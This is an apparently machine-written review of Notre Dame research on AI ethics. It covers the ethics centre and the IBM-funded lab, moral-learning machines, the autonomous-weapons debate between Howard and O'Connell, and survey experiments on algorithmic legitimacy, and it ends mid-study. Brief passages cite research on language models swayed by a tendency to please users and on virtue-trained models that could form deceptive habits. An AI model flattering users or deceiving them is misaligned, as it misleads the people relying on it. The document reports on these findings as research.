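# Notre Dame faculty research on AI ethics, governance and the social effects of AI

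## The scholars, their institutions and the questions they study

The University of Notre Dame is a Catholic research university in Indiana. Scholars there in philosophy, law, theology, business, economics and computer science study the ethics, governance and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Their methods and views differ. Some build and test software, some interpret the law of war, and others run surveys. Two of them take opposite positions on whether armies should have weapons that choose their own targets. Many have been affiliated with the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC), which the university announced in 2019 to link faculty from many departments, or with the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab (the Tech Ethics Lab), which it opened in 2020 with money from the computer company IBM.

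### The questions

Don Howard, a philosopher of science, and Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, disagree about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Howard would allow them under regulation, while O'Connell would ban them. Howard also argues for machines that learn morality, drawing on virtue ethics, the view that right action comes from good, trained character more than from rules or calculating consequences. In remarks to the Irish Rover, a student newspaper at Notre Dame, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan traced that tradition to Confucius and his students in the East and to the Greeks in the West. The university's theologians also draw on virtue ethics, but they use it quite differently from Howard.

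Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist who has since left Notre Dame, worked on algorithmic accountability, which concerns who must explain, justify and answer for a decision made with an algorithm. One such question is whether the bank, the firm that wrote its software, or nobody owes an explanation to an applicant whose loan the software turned down. The economist Yong Suk Lee studies how automation and AI affect jobs. Part of the research on accountability and regulation uses randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a situation and compare their responses. Because chance decides who sees which version, a difference in responses too large to be luck must come from the version and not from differences between the people who saw it.

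The computer scientists ask whether AI systems work, and for whom. Kevin Bowyer tests face recognition, where a central concern is fairness between groups. A system is fair in this sense if its errors, or its favourable decisions, fall about equally on groups such as men and women. A system that is right 99 times in 100 can still make most of its mistakes about one group, and it may distribute errors equally but not favourable decisions, or the reverse. Newer work deals with language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. They learn from very large bodies of text to predict which words come next, which lets them answer questions, summarise documents or write code.

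### ND-TEC and the Lab, 2019 to 2023

The university announced ND-TEC on 24 September 2019. The law professor Mark McKenna was interim director, and 15 new faculty posts were planned, according to Notre Dame News' *New Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center to address big questions* (2019). The centre's first public event was a set of panels in Washington on deepfakes. The centre was small at first. The student magazine Scholastic counted 16 affiliated faculty in *Notre Dame Develops Technology Ethics Center*, and McKenna told its reporter that the centre was still working out its structure.

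On 30 June 2020, McKenna became founding director of the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center (ND-TEC), and the university and IBM launched the Tech Ethics Lab, according to the centre's news list. IBM committed $20 million over ten years. The Lab was originally a separate unit inside the centre, according to ND-TEC's page *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab*. Under that arrangement, ND-TEC would do research and teaching across the disciplines, and the Lab would do applied work, turning ethics into models that companies and governments could use. The Lab had its own founding director, Elizabeth Renieris, who came from fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Elizabeth M. Renieris appointed founding director*.

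The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab spent a good part of its early money outside the university. For 2022–23 it awarded a total of more than $930,000 to nearly 20 projects on the theme "Auditing AI", with teams from nine countries, according to its *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Announces Award Winners From Second Annual CFP*.

Martin came to Notre Dame in 2020 and took over ND-TEC from McKenna on 1 July 2021. Fox (2021), in *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center*, described the centre's mission as research, curriculum, and work on technology policy with industry, nonprofits and government. An undergraduate minor followed in 2022. Martin was director until 2023 and has been dean of Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, a school of information systems and public policy, since 1 July 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz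 III Dean* confirms the dates of both posts.

An undated list of ND-TEC's *Affiliated Faculty* has 20 names from a range of fields. Computer scientists, including Bowyer, are the largest group. The others include the law professor Bruce Huber, the theologian Gerald McKenny, a chemist, an information technology professor from the business side of the university, the retired Air Force major general Robert Latiff, and Howard. The list is out of date, since it still has Renieris as the Lab's director. It is also missing some people at Notre Dame who work on these questions, such as O'Connell and Lee.

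### What became of ND-TEC

In November 2023 Sullivan became acting director of ND-TEC, and the computer scientist Nuno Moniz became managing director of the Lab, reporting to Sullivan. Garry's *ND-TEC and Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab announce new leadership* reported that the centre then reached about 30 faculty from more than a dozen academic units. That was nearly double the early figure, and the announcement gave no sign that the centre was about to wind down.

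But Sullivan already held two larger posts, as director of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study and of the new Ethics Initiative, a university-wide programme of hiring, teaching and research. On 25 July 2024 the Institute for Advanced Study became the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. The university announced that the Lab "will now be a key element of the Institute" but did not mention ND-TEC. A month later the Lab invited grant applications under the Ethics Initiative.

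ND-TEC's own online record becomes sparse before that. In mid-2024 the newest item in Notre Dame News' *News by Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center* was from 14 September 2023, about a hackers' roundtable. In spring 2024 the latest courses listed on its *Technology Ethics Minor* page were from autumn 2023. Today the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good's *What is DELTA?* lists the Lab, but not ND-TEC, among the institute's main parts.

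None of these documents gives a date on which ND-TEC closed or merged. Most likely, the institute absorbed its functions without any formal act. ND-TEC and the Institute for Advanced Study ran joint fellowships in technology ethics in 2020, and after 2023 they had the same director. The Lab began as part of ND-TEC and in effect continued after the centre ended. Lee became the institute's first program chair in technology ethics, according to the Notre Dame Ethics Initiative's *2025 Year-End Update* (2025), and founded a Future of Labor Lab. Elsewhere on campus, for example, the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society has a lab that studies trust in biometric and AI-assisted systems.

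### The Lab today

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab has two directors, according to its *2025-2026 Annual Report*. Megan McDermott, whose background is in anthropology and international development, runs the Notre Dame side, and Sara Berger, a research scientist, runs IBM's. A steering committee with three members from the university and three from the company oversees them. The report also describes the year's research grants, a conference in New York for nearly 200 people, a training scheme for journalists, and fellowships for doctoral students, some of whom spend a summer at IBM.

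In August 2025 the Lab added three program chairs, Notre Dame professors who each receive $100,000 a year for a renewable three-year term. Walton reported in *Meng Jiang, Paul Scherz, and Tim Weninger named ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab* that the money is for a research programme that fits the Lab's vision and mission. Meng Jiang, who works on language processing, spent the first year pairing students with faculty to build datasets on topics such as moral reasoning in language models. Tim Weninger, who studies how people create and consume information online, started several projects with IBM and partnerships with the consultancy Deloitte and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Paul Scherz is a theologian who also trained in genetics.

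The largest body of recent research is a set of eleven projects on language models that began in 2024. They paired ten Notre Dame faculty members with 15 IBM researchers and cost almost $300,000 in total. The projects ended in December 2025 and had produced 21 papers by the time of the annual report. For 2026 the Lab moved its grants to research on human dignity and agency at work as companies adopt AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision. It received ten proposals and funded five for a first phase of up to $20,000 each. Notre Dame scholars lead three of the five, whereas the previous round's rules barred them from leading an outside grant.

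### Scherz on agency, Sullivan on DELTA

Scherz's main contribution so far is *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green 2025), a book for a Vatican research group. It argues that computer scientists define an agent by the results it achieves, whereas responsible human agency means voluntary action, freely chosen for reasons and for the sake of human goods. It also argues that AI has no such agency and often weakens ours through manipulation, the loss of skills and the handing of political decisions to algorithms. As remedies, it proposes regulation and better design. Its premises are openly theological (humans bear the image of God), but much of the complaint about lost skills and manipulation would stand without them.

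Sullivan's September 2025 DELTA framework is named for five principles: dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. According to a description quoted by Daily Nous (2025), Christian institutions must look beyond an "ethical floor" of safety, privacy and transparency and ask what kind of people the technology is making of its users. The framework is a programme of moral formation more than a research finding. Heinzekehr, in *Notre Dame faculty member appointed consultant to USCCB task force*, counts over 80 training sessions and events in its first year or so, but this is not yet evidence that anybody uses AI differently afterwards.

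In December 2025 the Lilly Endowment, a private foundation that supports religious, educational and community projects, gave the institute $50.8 million for DELTA. That is two and a half times what IBM has promised the Lab over ten years. So the best-funded work on AI ethics at Notre Dame is now explicitly Christian, and a foundation pays for it rather than a technology company.

### IBM's money and the Lab's independence

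IBM sells AI and also pays for research on AI ethics. A sponsor can have a good deal of influence without suppressing awkward results. It can help choose the topics, and its employees can sit on the research teams. IBM's 2020 commitment ends around 2030, so a lab that hopes for a renewal has a reason not to embarrass the company. IBM also stands to gain in reputation, and the Lab is frank about this. Its *About Us* page, on the university's website, includes the sentence "Industry must prove to the world that we can be responsible", where "we" can only mean industry.

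The two partners are equals on paper. The Lab's *People* page describes a steering committee with a co-chair from each side. Each partner has three of the six votes, so neither can outvote the other. IBM's seats belong to the chief operating officer of its research division, a controller, and Betsy Greytok, a vice president who also co-chairs the company's internal AI ethics board. Neither that page nor the annual report explains what happens when the committee splits, or whether either partner can stop a project or hold back a publication.

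The terms for outside grants are clearer and fairly protective. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024-2025 Call for Proposals* barred people affiliated with IBM from applying, let recipients keep ownership of their work and required them to release it under an open licence. Those terms would make it hard to suppress a finding. They applied to that round of grants, however, and the eleven language-model projects were set up differently, with at least one IBM researcher on every team. One of the eleven built a tool for measuring the business value of spending on AI ethics, which is a reasonable subject but also one a company would be likely to choose.

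The Lab does fund some work that conflicts with its sponsor's interests, at least at the level of general argument. It helped pay for the editing and publication of Scherz and Green's book, which calls for legal limits on AI and argues that a system built for a small business will usually serve human agency better than one from "a large and centralized corporation". One of the 2026 grants supports a project by Heng Xu, Cam Kormylo and Nan Zhang, who argue that AI agents at work should offer people options and never make the choice for them. IBM sells such agents and has no commercial reason to want that conclusion. Funding a critical study of a particular IBM product would be a harder test, but the annual report's summaries of the eleven projects do not name any IBM product as an object of study.

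The worry about the sponsor's influence also applies to some scholars more than others. Howard, O'Connell, Martin and Bowyer are not listed among the project faculty in the 2025–26 report, although Martin ran the centre that housed the Lab. Lee is listed as co-leader of one of the new grants on AI and work, and the computer scientists who evaluate language models are listed too. Readers have more reason to check their results for the sponsor's influence than the arguments about weapons or the tests of face recognition.

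## Moral machines and autonomous weapons

An artificial moral agent is a machine that sorts actions into right and wrong and acts on the result. Howard and Ioan Muntean worked for several years on a model of an agent that would learn morality from examples, and Howard later drew on the idea to defend autonomous weapons. O'Connell holds that no machine should decide to kill, however well it has learned morality.

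### The Howard–Muntean model

Most designers of moral machines had either written rules into them or had them calculate consequences. Muntean and Howard (2014), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, instead combined a version of virtue ethics adapted to machines with evolutionary computation, which develops programs through random change and selection. People gain virtues such as courage or fairness through practice. A neural network, a program that passes numbers through many adjustable connections, also gains its tendencies from examples, without anyone having to write down the rule it ends up following. Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, based their design on this similarity. They argued that a moral agent should learn patterns from data about human behaviour rather than follow a rulebook.

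The procedure starts with a collection of cases and people's actions or judgments in them. A computer then creates a population of neural networks that differ in wiring and connection strength. It scores each network on how well it fits the human data, keeps the better ones, and makes the next generation from them with small random changes. After many generations, it gives a surviving network an action that was not in the data. In their 2016 paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the network classifies the action as morally right, wrong or neutral.

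Their worked example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1974 essay on lifeboat ethics, in which the people in a boat with few spare places must decide what to do about a larger number of swimmers. Such a case is easy to express in numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a boat has 10 free places and 30 people are in the water. One line of data might describe a crew that takes in ten swimmers, with the human verdict "right". Another might describe a crew that takes in nobody, with the verdict "wrong", and a third a full boat that takes in nobody, with the verdict "neutral". After the networks have evolved on several hundred such lines, the best one is given a new case, in which a boat with four free places takes in one swimmer out of six. It returns a verdict even though no programmer decided how many empty seats make a refusal wrong.

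The machine's verdict can be no better than the examples it learns from. The 2016 paper describes its data as typical human behaviour, which is often not good. Somebody would have to choose which examples the machine should treat as good, just as parents choose which examples to praise when they raise a child to be honest.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke 2022) identifies other gaps. Searching through every possible wiring and setting of a network would take far too much computation, the definition of a "fit" network is ambiguous, and crucial implementation details are missing. The only results were fragments of an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data. The criticism about fitness is the most serious, because scoring networks on moral quality presupposes what the machine was supposed to learn.

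### Later virtuous machines and language models

Stenseke then built what he called the first technical implementation of virtuous agents. In each run, 100 simulated agents fetched food from islands and sometimes fell into the water. Each agent had levels of courage, generosity and honesty between −1 and 1. Courage affected whether it tried to rescue a drowning neighbour, and generosity whether it fed a hungry one. After each act, the program strengthened or weakened the trait involved, depending on whether the act had raised the agent's "eudaimonia", or flourishing, which Stenseke defined differently for different populations. Agents whose flourishing combined selfish and selfless goals averaged 1.84 on his index of deaths, compared with 2.45 for agents that did not learn and 3.04 for purely selfish ones. Agents that sought praise averaged 2.22, only slightly better than those that did not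 learn, partly because praise encouraged reckless rescues.

Stenseke's agents learned their dispositions, but he had to supply the idea of the good that shaped them. He also tied each kind of event to one virtue, so the agents never had to choose between, say, honesty and kindness. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the virtues as separate goals during training, rather than combining them into a single score, so that such conflicts stay visible.

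Language models have since overtaken the Howard–Muntean model at predicting human verdicts on new cases, which was the aim in 2016. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early step, Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from crowd workers in the United States. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 moral cases to people and to general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another (about 88%).

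The reasons that people and models gave matched less well. For everyday moral cases, the principles they cited had an overlap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why. The overlap among people was only 0.42, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The three leading models cited much more similar principles, with an overlap of 0.69 among themselves.

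Language models' moral verdicts can also be unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 stories of personal conflict and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Given the same story repeatedly, DeepSeek V3 reached the same verdict every time in only 86.6% of cases. Alterations were most likely to change a model's verdict on stories where its verdict already varied without them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve moral judgment by rewarding a model for good arguments. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but a new framing or a tendency to please the user could still sway its judgment.

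Virtue ethics has moved into commercial AI. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models aims at "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", a phrase that *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) quotes as a reason to study models trained on virtue-based instructions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives a general reason for caution, since the same machinery that makes honesty a stable habit could also make deception one. This concern applies to Howard's moral learners too, and matters most if they carry weapons.

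### Howard's case against a ban

Howard (2022), in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons*, argued that states can control autonomous weapons without a total ban. He adapted the article for general readers as *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Howard thinks it is enough for a machine to obey the law of war better than the average soldier does. Critics ask whether a machine can obey it without error, but human soldiers do not meet that standard either. He follows the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* relied on a US Army medical study of troops in Iraq. Howard calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or saw and did not report, "staggering".

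Howard argues that machines should do better than soldiers because they feel no fear, fatigue or anger over a friend's death. A soldier in doubt may have to shoot in self-defence, while a robot can hold its fire and risk destruction. This is plausible, but the study measures how often soldiers fail, and Howard has no matching figure for autonomous weapons, which may fail in ways that soldiers do not.

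Arkin's design makes the robot hold fire by default. Engineers program in the law of armed conflict and the mission's rules of engagement, and one component blocks fire unless the situation meets every condition. If the robot cannot identify the target with confidence, it does not shoot. A human operator can override the block, but the system first warns that a war crime may follow. Howard calls the blocking component the "Ethical Adaptor", apparently by mistake, since Arkin calls it the ethical governor. Arkin's ethical adaptor is a separate part that tightens the robot's restrictions after something has gone wrong.

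Howard's test case is the October 2015 American air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He writes that a drone on Arkin's model would have carried the coordinates of protected sites and would not have fired on the hospital unless a human overrode it. But this assumes that the coordinates had reached the aircraft. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that November that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list that would have identified the hospital. A drone sent off in the same hurry might have lacked the list too, and would then have had to recognise the building from the air. The attack shows that a human crew may fire on a protected site, but not that a drone in the same position would have held back.

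Howard answers three objections to autonomous weapons. One, from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, is that machines cannot tell combatants from civilians. He replies that this is a question for research and that the difficulty depends on the task. A red cross painted on a roof is easy to recognise. The British Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, only has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. This is his best reply, but it defends only some autonomous weapons, and not the checkpoint sentry.

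No list of rules covers every situation on a battlefield, so Howard wants to add moral learning of the kind he developed with Muntean. Arkin himself objects that operators could not predict a learning system and that it could not give the reasoning behind its choices. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too and that their justifications are mostly rationalisations after the fact, so we should not ask more of robots. He adds that engineers are making progress on methods for explaining what a network does. The comparison with people is weak. A court can question a soldier, compare the answers with other evidence and send the soldier to prison. If a robot's explanations were equally unreliable, investigators could check them only against the network itself, which they could not read in the first place.

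Others object that people disagree about which morality to program. Howard welcomes variety among robots because people learn from their moral differences, and he says the Geneva Conventions already provide a consensus for war. But governments that accept the Conventions still apply them differently, for instance when they judge how many civilian deaths a military target justifies. The overlap that Machidon and colleagues found among the leading models also suggests that machines from a few large developers might show little of the variety Howard hopes for.

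### Article 36 review as the alternative

Howard would build on Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions instead of banning autonomous weapons. The article obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Howard counts 174 states that have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its new weapons anyway. Turkey, a NATO member and a large exporter of drones, has never joined the protocol, and neither have India and Israel. Howard therefore overstates its reach when he says that every major nation except the United States has ratified it, including all other NATO members.

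A group of government experts would first write specifications for what an autonomous weapon must be able to do. It might have to recognise a protected emblem or a surrendering soldier, or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The experts would also agree on performance tests, similar to those for airliner control systems. Manufacturers would have to show that the weapon performs in realistic trials, but would not have to reveal their software. Each state would still certify its own weapons, but would file the certificates with the United Nations or the International Committee of the Red Cross.

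Howard acknowledges that some existing reviews are perfunctory, that few states confirm they carry them out regularly, and that a government can avoid one by calling a weapon a modification of an old model. His specifications would give outsiders a standard to hold a government to, but no way to check whether a weapon meets it, because the state that wants the weapon would also judge whether it passes.

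### O'Connell's case for a ban

In her 2014 chapter *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell argues that law and ethics presuppose a human conscience in the decision to kill, and that people should not hand that decision over even to a machine that could imitate a conscience. Lethal force is lawful only where it is necessary, and even a soldier with a legal right to kill still has to make a moral judgment about whether to do so. In rare cases, conscience may require a person to disobey the law. O'Connell would object even if a computer could apply the rules of targeting as well as an experienced military lawyer, which she concedes might happen one day, much as computers came to beat people at chess.

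O'Connell is most concerned about the time that can pass between a human's decision and the killing. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from the target but decides at the moment of the strike. Somebody might program an autonomous weapon months or years before it kills, without knowing whom it will kill or why. Accountability then breaks down, because criminal law requires a guilty mind and a computer has none. In her view, law and ethics lose their power to restrain without accountability.

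The treaty she proposed would require a human to make the decision to kill at or very near the time of impact. The interval between decision and impact could vary with the target, and defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome could have more freedom. She gave no figure in minutes or hours, so negotiators would have to settle the hardest question, how long the interval could be. A strict version might require a way to abort an intercontinental missile after launch, which she saw as an advantage of the treaty.

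In 2014, O'Connell wrote that existing law supported a ban on autonomous weapons only by inference and analogy. In her 2023 article *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that existing law already makes these weapons unlawful and that a treaty would only make this explicit. She appeals to natural law, the view that some legal principles rest on permanent moral truths that governments cannot reinterpret. She also argues that the weapons are unpredictable. A weapon programmed to attack members of the Islamic State might learn to attack protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government also calls them terrorists and treats them as such. Such a weapon might even start a war, in which case careful targeting afterwards would not make its use lawful.

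This second argument supports only part of her conclusion, because it applies to weapons that go on learning after launch and not to a missile with fixed software that looks for tanks. The argument from conscience does apply to the missile, but if autonomous weapons really did kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. O'Connell answers that even a bad decision by a human being respects the victim's dignity more than mechanised slaughter does. Readers who do not share her view of dignity may doubt that the victim is any better off, and they will find her argument from accountability stronger.

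She thinks the military powers resist a ban because they follow realism, the theory that a state's security depends above all on its armed strength. A realist government will try to reinterpret a law that slows it down in an arms race. In her view, this explains why China, Russia and the United States, otherwise rivals, have worked together to prevent a ban.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

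Howard's two projects conflict at one point. He wants machines to develop moral habits through experience, as children do, and he wants states to certify weapons before use. But a test only covers the weapon as it was at the time, and if its network keeps adjusting in the field, the weapon soon differs from the one that was certified.

The obvious remedy is for the developer to train the network, submit a frozen version for review, and treat every later update as a new weapon. This would weaken Howard's proposal less than it may seem, because a frozen network keeps the habits it has already formed. But armies will want frequent updates, and they will again be tempted to call each one a minor modification. Developers could also put a learning system inside Arkin's fixed rules. Reviewers could check the rules, but applying them would still depend on learned perception to identify a building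 as a hospital.

Freezing also leaves the problem of cases that the testers did not try. Judging a family quarrel is very different from choosing a target, but the finding that altered stories can flip a model's verdict suggests that any test built on a limited set of scenes may miss failures. A review before use is therefore credible for a frozen weapon with a narrow task, such as Brimstone, but much less credible for the broad moral learner that Howard meant by "virtuous" in his title.

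### The UN talks and the prospects for a ban

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the effort failed. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, and campaigners also blamed the United States. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

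Howard predicted this. He thinks the demand for a ban wasted years, because the major powers were never going to accept one. Yet the expert group he proposes would work under the same convention and face the same veto. In 2021 the American representative offered only a non-binding code of conduct, and in 2026 the major powers would not even open negotiations on rules whose content was still undecided. His plan does have one practical advantage, since any state can improve its own weapons reviews without waiting for the others.

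Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. O'Connell's model is the 1997 landmine treaty, which most countries joined without the United States, Russia or China. She argues that a ban would turn any state that used the weapons into a lawbreaker, and that this label matters even when nobody can enforce the ban. The landmine treaty supports her only in part. Its members gave up a weapon that many of them had used, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than one on mines, since a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A ban without the main military powers could make the weapons harder to defend in public and keep them out of its members' armies, but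 the countries most likely to build them could still do so.

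## Accountability, regulation and work

O'Connell's worry that nobody answers for a machine's decision also arises outside war, when software turns down a loan or sorts job applicants. Kirsten Martin addressed this worry before she came to Notre Dame, arguing in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2017) that a firm that develops an algorithm remains responsible for some of what happens when other people use it.

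### Martin on the designer's responsibility

Martin's argument starts from the claim that algorithms embody value choices. The developers of a program that ranks loan applicants, for example, have to choose what to predict (such as repayment rather than the hardship a refusal would cause), which past loans the program should learn from, and how many reliable borrowers it may turn away to avoid one defaulter. Each choice helps some people at the expense of others. Martin calls algorithms "value-laden" because they have moral consequences, support or undercut ethical principles, and strengthen or weaken people's rights and dignity.

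Developers also decide which tasks people do and which the program does. In lending, for example, they can have the program give a loan officer its score and reasons and let the officer overrule it, or they can have the program send the rejection letter itself. With the second design, nobody at the bank can take responsibility for a particular refusal, because the developer gave nobody there a part in the decision. Martin concludes that the developer should then answer for the decision's ethical effects. On this view, a firm takes on more responsibility, not less, when it sells a system too complex for anyone else to understand or correct.

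A developer might try to avoid responsibility by adding a token human, such as a clerk who has ten seconds to approve each loan refusal and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Martin partly closes this gap in later work by asking whether people can identify, judge and correct the system's mistakes, which the clerk cannot do. Her argument concerns moral responsibility, however, and does not settle how a court should divide damages between the developer and the bank that chose the product. It also fits a purpose-built loan program better than a language model that thousands of companies adapt to their own uses. When a company builds a lending tool on such a model, that company assigns the roles, so it would bear most of the responsibility Martin describes and the model's developer would bear less.

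### Moral distance

People find it easier to harm someone they never see. Philosophers call this moral distance, and have used it to explain cruelty in bureaucracies and killing by remote-controlled drone. Carolina Villegas-Galaviz, then at ND-TEC, worked with Martin to apply the idea to AI. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* argues that automation puts people further apart in place, time and culture. The paper says automation also adds to the distance that bureaucracy creates through orders from above, rigid rules, and long chains of contributors in which nobody feels responsible for the result.

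One of their examples is Amazon's use of software to rate delivery drivers and dismiss them by automated email. A supervisor who had once driven the route might have understood why a driver's figures were bad one week, and would have had to dismiss the driver in person. Another example is university admissions. Only one in twenty students in Spain gets the top grade, so a program that converts grades mechanically will underrate Spanish applicants compared with those from countries with more generous marking.

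Villegas-Galaviz and Martin propose the ethics of care as a remedy. The psychologist Carol Gilligan set out this approach in 1982, and it puts the needs of particular people ahead of impartial rules. They argue that developers should attend to the relationships, circumstances and vulnerabilities of the people a system affects, and give them a voice. They concede that distance can be useful, since a supervisor who knows the drivers may favour friends. They do not explain what to do when care for one applicant conflicts with equal treatment of the others. They rely on examples and did not measure whether automation makes managers harsher.

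Voice is the easiest of these ideas to turn into a rule, because a company can give the dismissed driver someone to appeal to. Martin and the law professor Ari Waldman had already tested how much an appeal affects public opinion.

### Which automated decisions people accept

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine vignette experiments, which are surveys that randomly vary the details of a short story. ND-TEC funded the experiments. Each survey had 384 to 538 American respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read 20 to 30 stories about a company's decision and rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100, without seeing the numbers. The surveys produced more than 113,000 ratings in total.

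The decisions concerned online advertisements, song suggestions, video removal, hiring and insurance claims. Depending on the survey, the stories also differed in whether the result was good or bad for the person, whether the program had used the person's race or the day of the week, and what safeguard the company offered. This let the researchers estimate how many points each detail added or subtracted.

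In the survey that varied only the decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered scores by 44 points. When the stories described only the decision, the more important decisions, hiring and insurance, scored 47 points lower than advertisements and songs. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because the insurance program chose which claims to pay by predicting how likely the customer was to fight, and many people would object to that whoever did it.

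Race did the most damage. Martin and Waldman's average ratings, rounded here, were:

| Story | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard mentioned | 33 | −4 |
| Right to appeal | 36 | 18 |
| Race used, no safeguard mentioned | −34 | −44 |
| Race used, right to appeal | −25 | −33 |

Respondents viewed a good outcome from a program that used race less favorably than a bad outcome from one that did not. An appeal helped most after a bad outcome, but the 22-point gain comes from comparing two surveys with different respondents. In the survey that combined outcomes and safeguards, an appeal added 8 points more than telling people that a program had made the decision.

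Other popular safeguards did worse than simple notice in the survey that varied only the decision and the safeguard. A human overseer or an impact assessment (a company's own study of its system's effects) scored between 6 and 7 points lower, and an annual outside audit scored 3 points lower. In another survey, the audit scored 3 points higher than notice.

The penalty for using race has little to do with automation. It was 40 points in a survey about decisions made by people and 42 in the matching survey about decisions made by programs. Respondents seem to have objected more to the reason for the decision than to the use of a program. This fits Martin and Waldman's advice that lawmakers limit what companies may base a decision on. They think European data protection law relies too heavily on procedures, such as the right to contest an automated decision.

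But the respondents knew that race was involved only because they read it in the story. Real applicants seldom find this out, and a program can discriminate without using race directly, through a stand-in such as a postcode. An outside audit is one of the few ways to discover this, so audits may still be worth requiring even if they do little for a company's reputation.

### Public acceptance and justice

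In the companion study *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin had 294 people rate government decisions made by a program and 305 rate the same decisions made by officials. The decisions concerned potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. Every scenario gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. In the scenarios with a program, the agency either told citizens it was using the program, hired a professional to oversee it, or did neither.

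Programs with an overseer scored an average of 9 points, compared with −4 for those with notice alone and −26 for those with neither. Officials working without a program averaged −9. Waldman and Martin had expected an overseer to help less as decisions became more important, but found roughly the reverse. Compared with notice, an overseer added 19 points for parole but only 2 for potholes. The 2-point gain was too small to rule out chance. Respondents also forgave programs' errors more readily than officials'. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered a program's score by 11 points and an official's by 15.

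Oddly, an overseer raised ratings for governments but lowered them for companies. Waldman and Martin note that governments and companies draw their legitimacy from different sources, so the same safeguard may not work equally well for both. Another difference is that the stories about government mentioned mistakes, which gave the overseer an obvious job to do.

The ratings measure perceived legitimacy, meaning how acceptable and rightful a decision seems, and a decision can seem rightful without being just. The researchers varied error rates independently of safeguards, so the overseer in these stories did not prevent any errors. If a program wrongly refuses care to one patient in five, a professional who leaves the refusals in place does not help those patients. Respondents still rated decisions with an overseer as more legitimate, and an agency could earn the same approval by hiring somebody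 who never overrules the program.

Approval can also mislead when a majority accepts a rule that harms a minority, or rejects a fair decision because it dislikes the result. Martin and Waldman write that they are not defending automated decisions on moral grounds, and the government study treats equality and dignity as separate questions. The scores also do not represent American opinion, since about four in ten respondents in the government study were aged 25 to 34 and the researchers did not seek a nationally representative sample. The differences between stories are more reliable than the average scores.

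### What regulation does to managers' plans

Yong Suk Lee and three co-authors studied the companies that would have to follow new AI rules. For *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), they ran a randomised online experiment with more than a thousand US managers in health care, transport and retail, broadly defined. Lee was at Stanford when the team first reported its results.

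All the managers read an introduction about the spread of AI. Some then read one of four texts about regulation. The first described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large firms assess their own AI systems. The second described the approach of the federal agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care. The third was a reminder that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already applies to AI, and the fourth covered California's data privacy law. The managers rated the importance of layoffs, bias, safety, privacy and transparency. They also said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, from none to ten or more.

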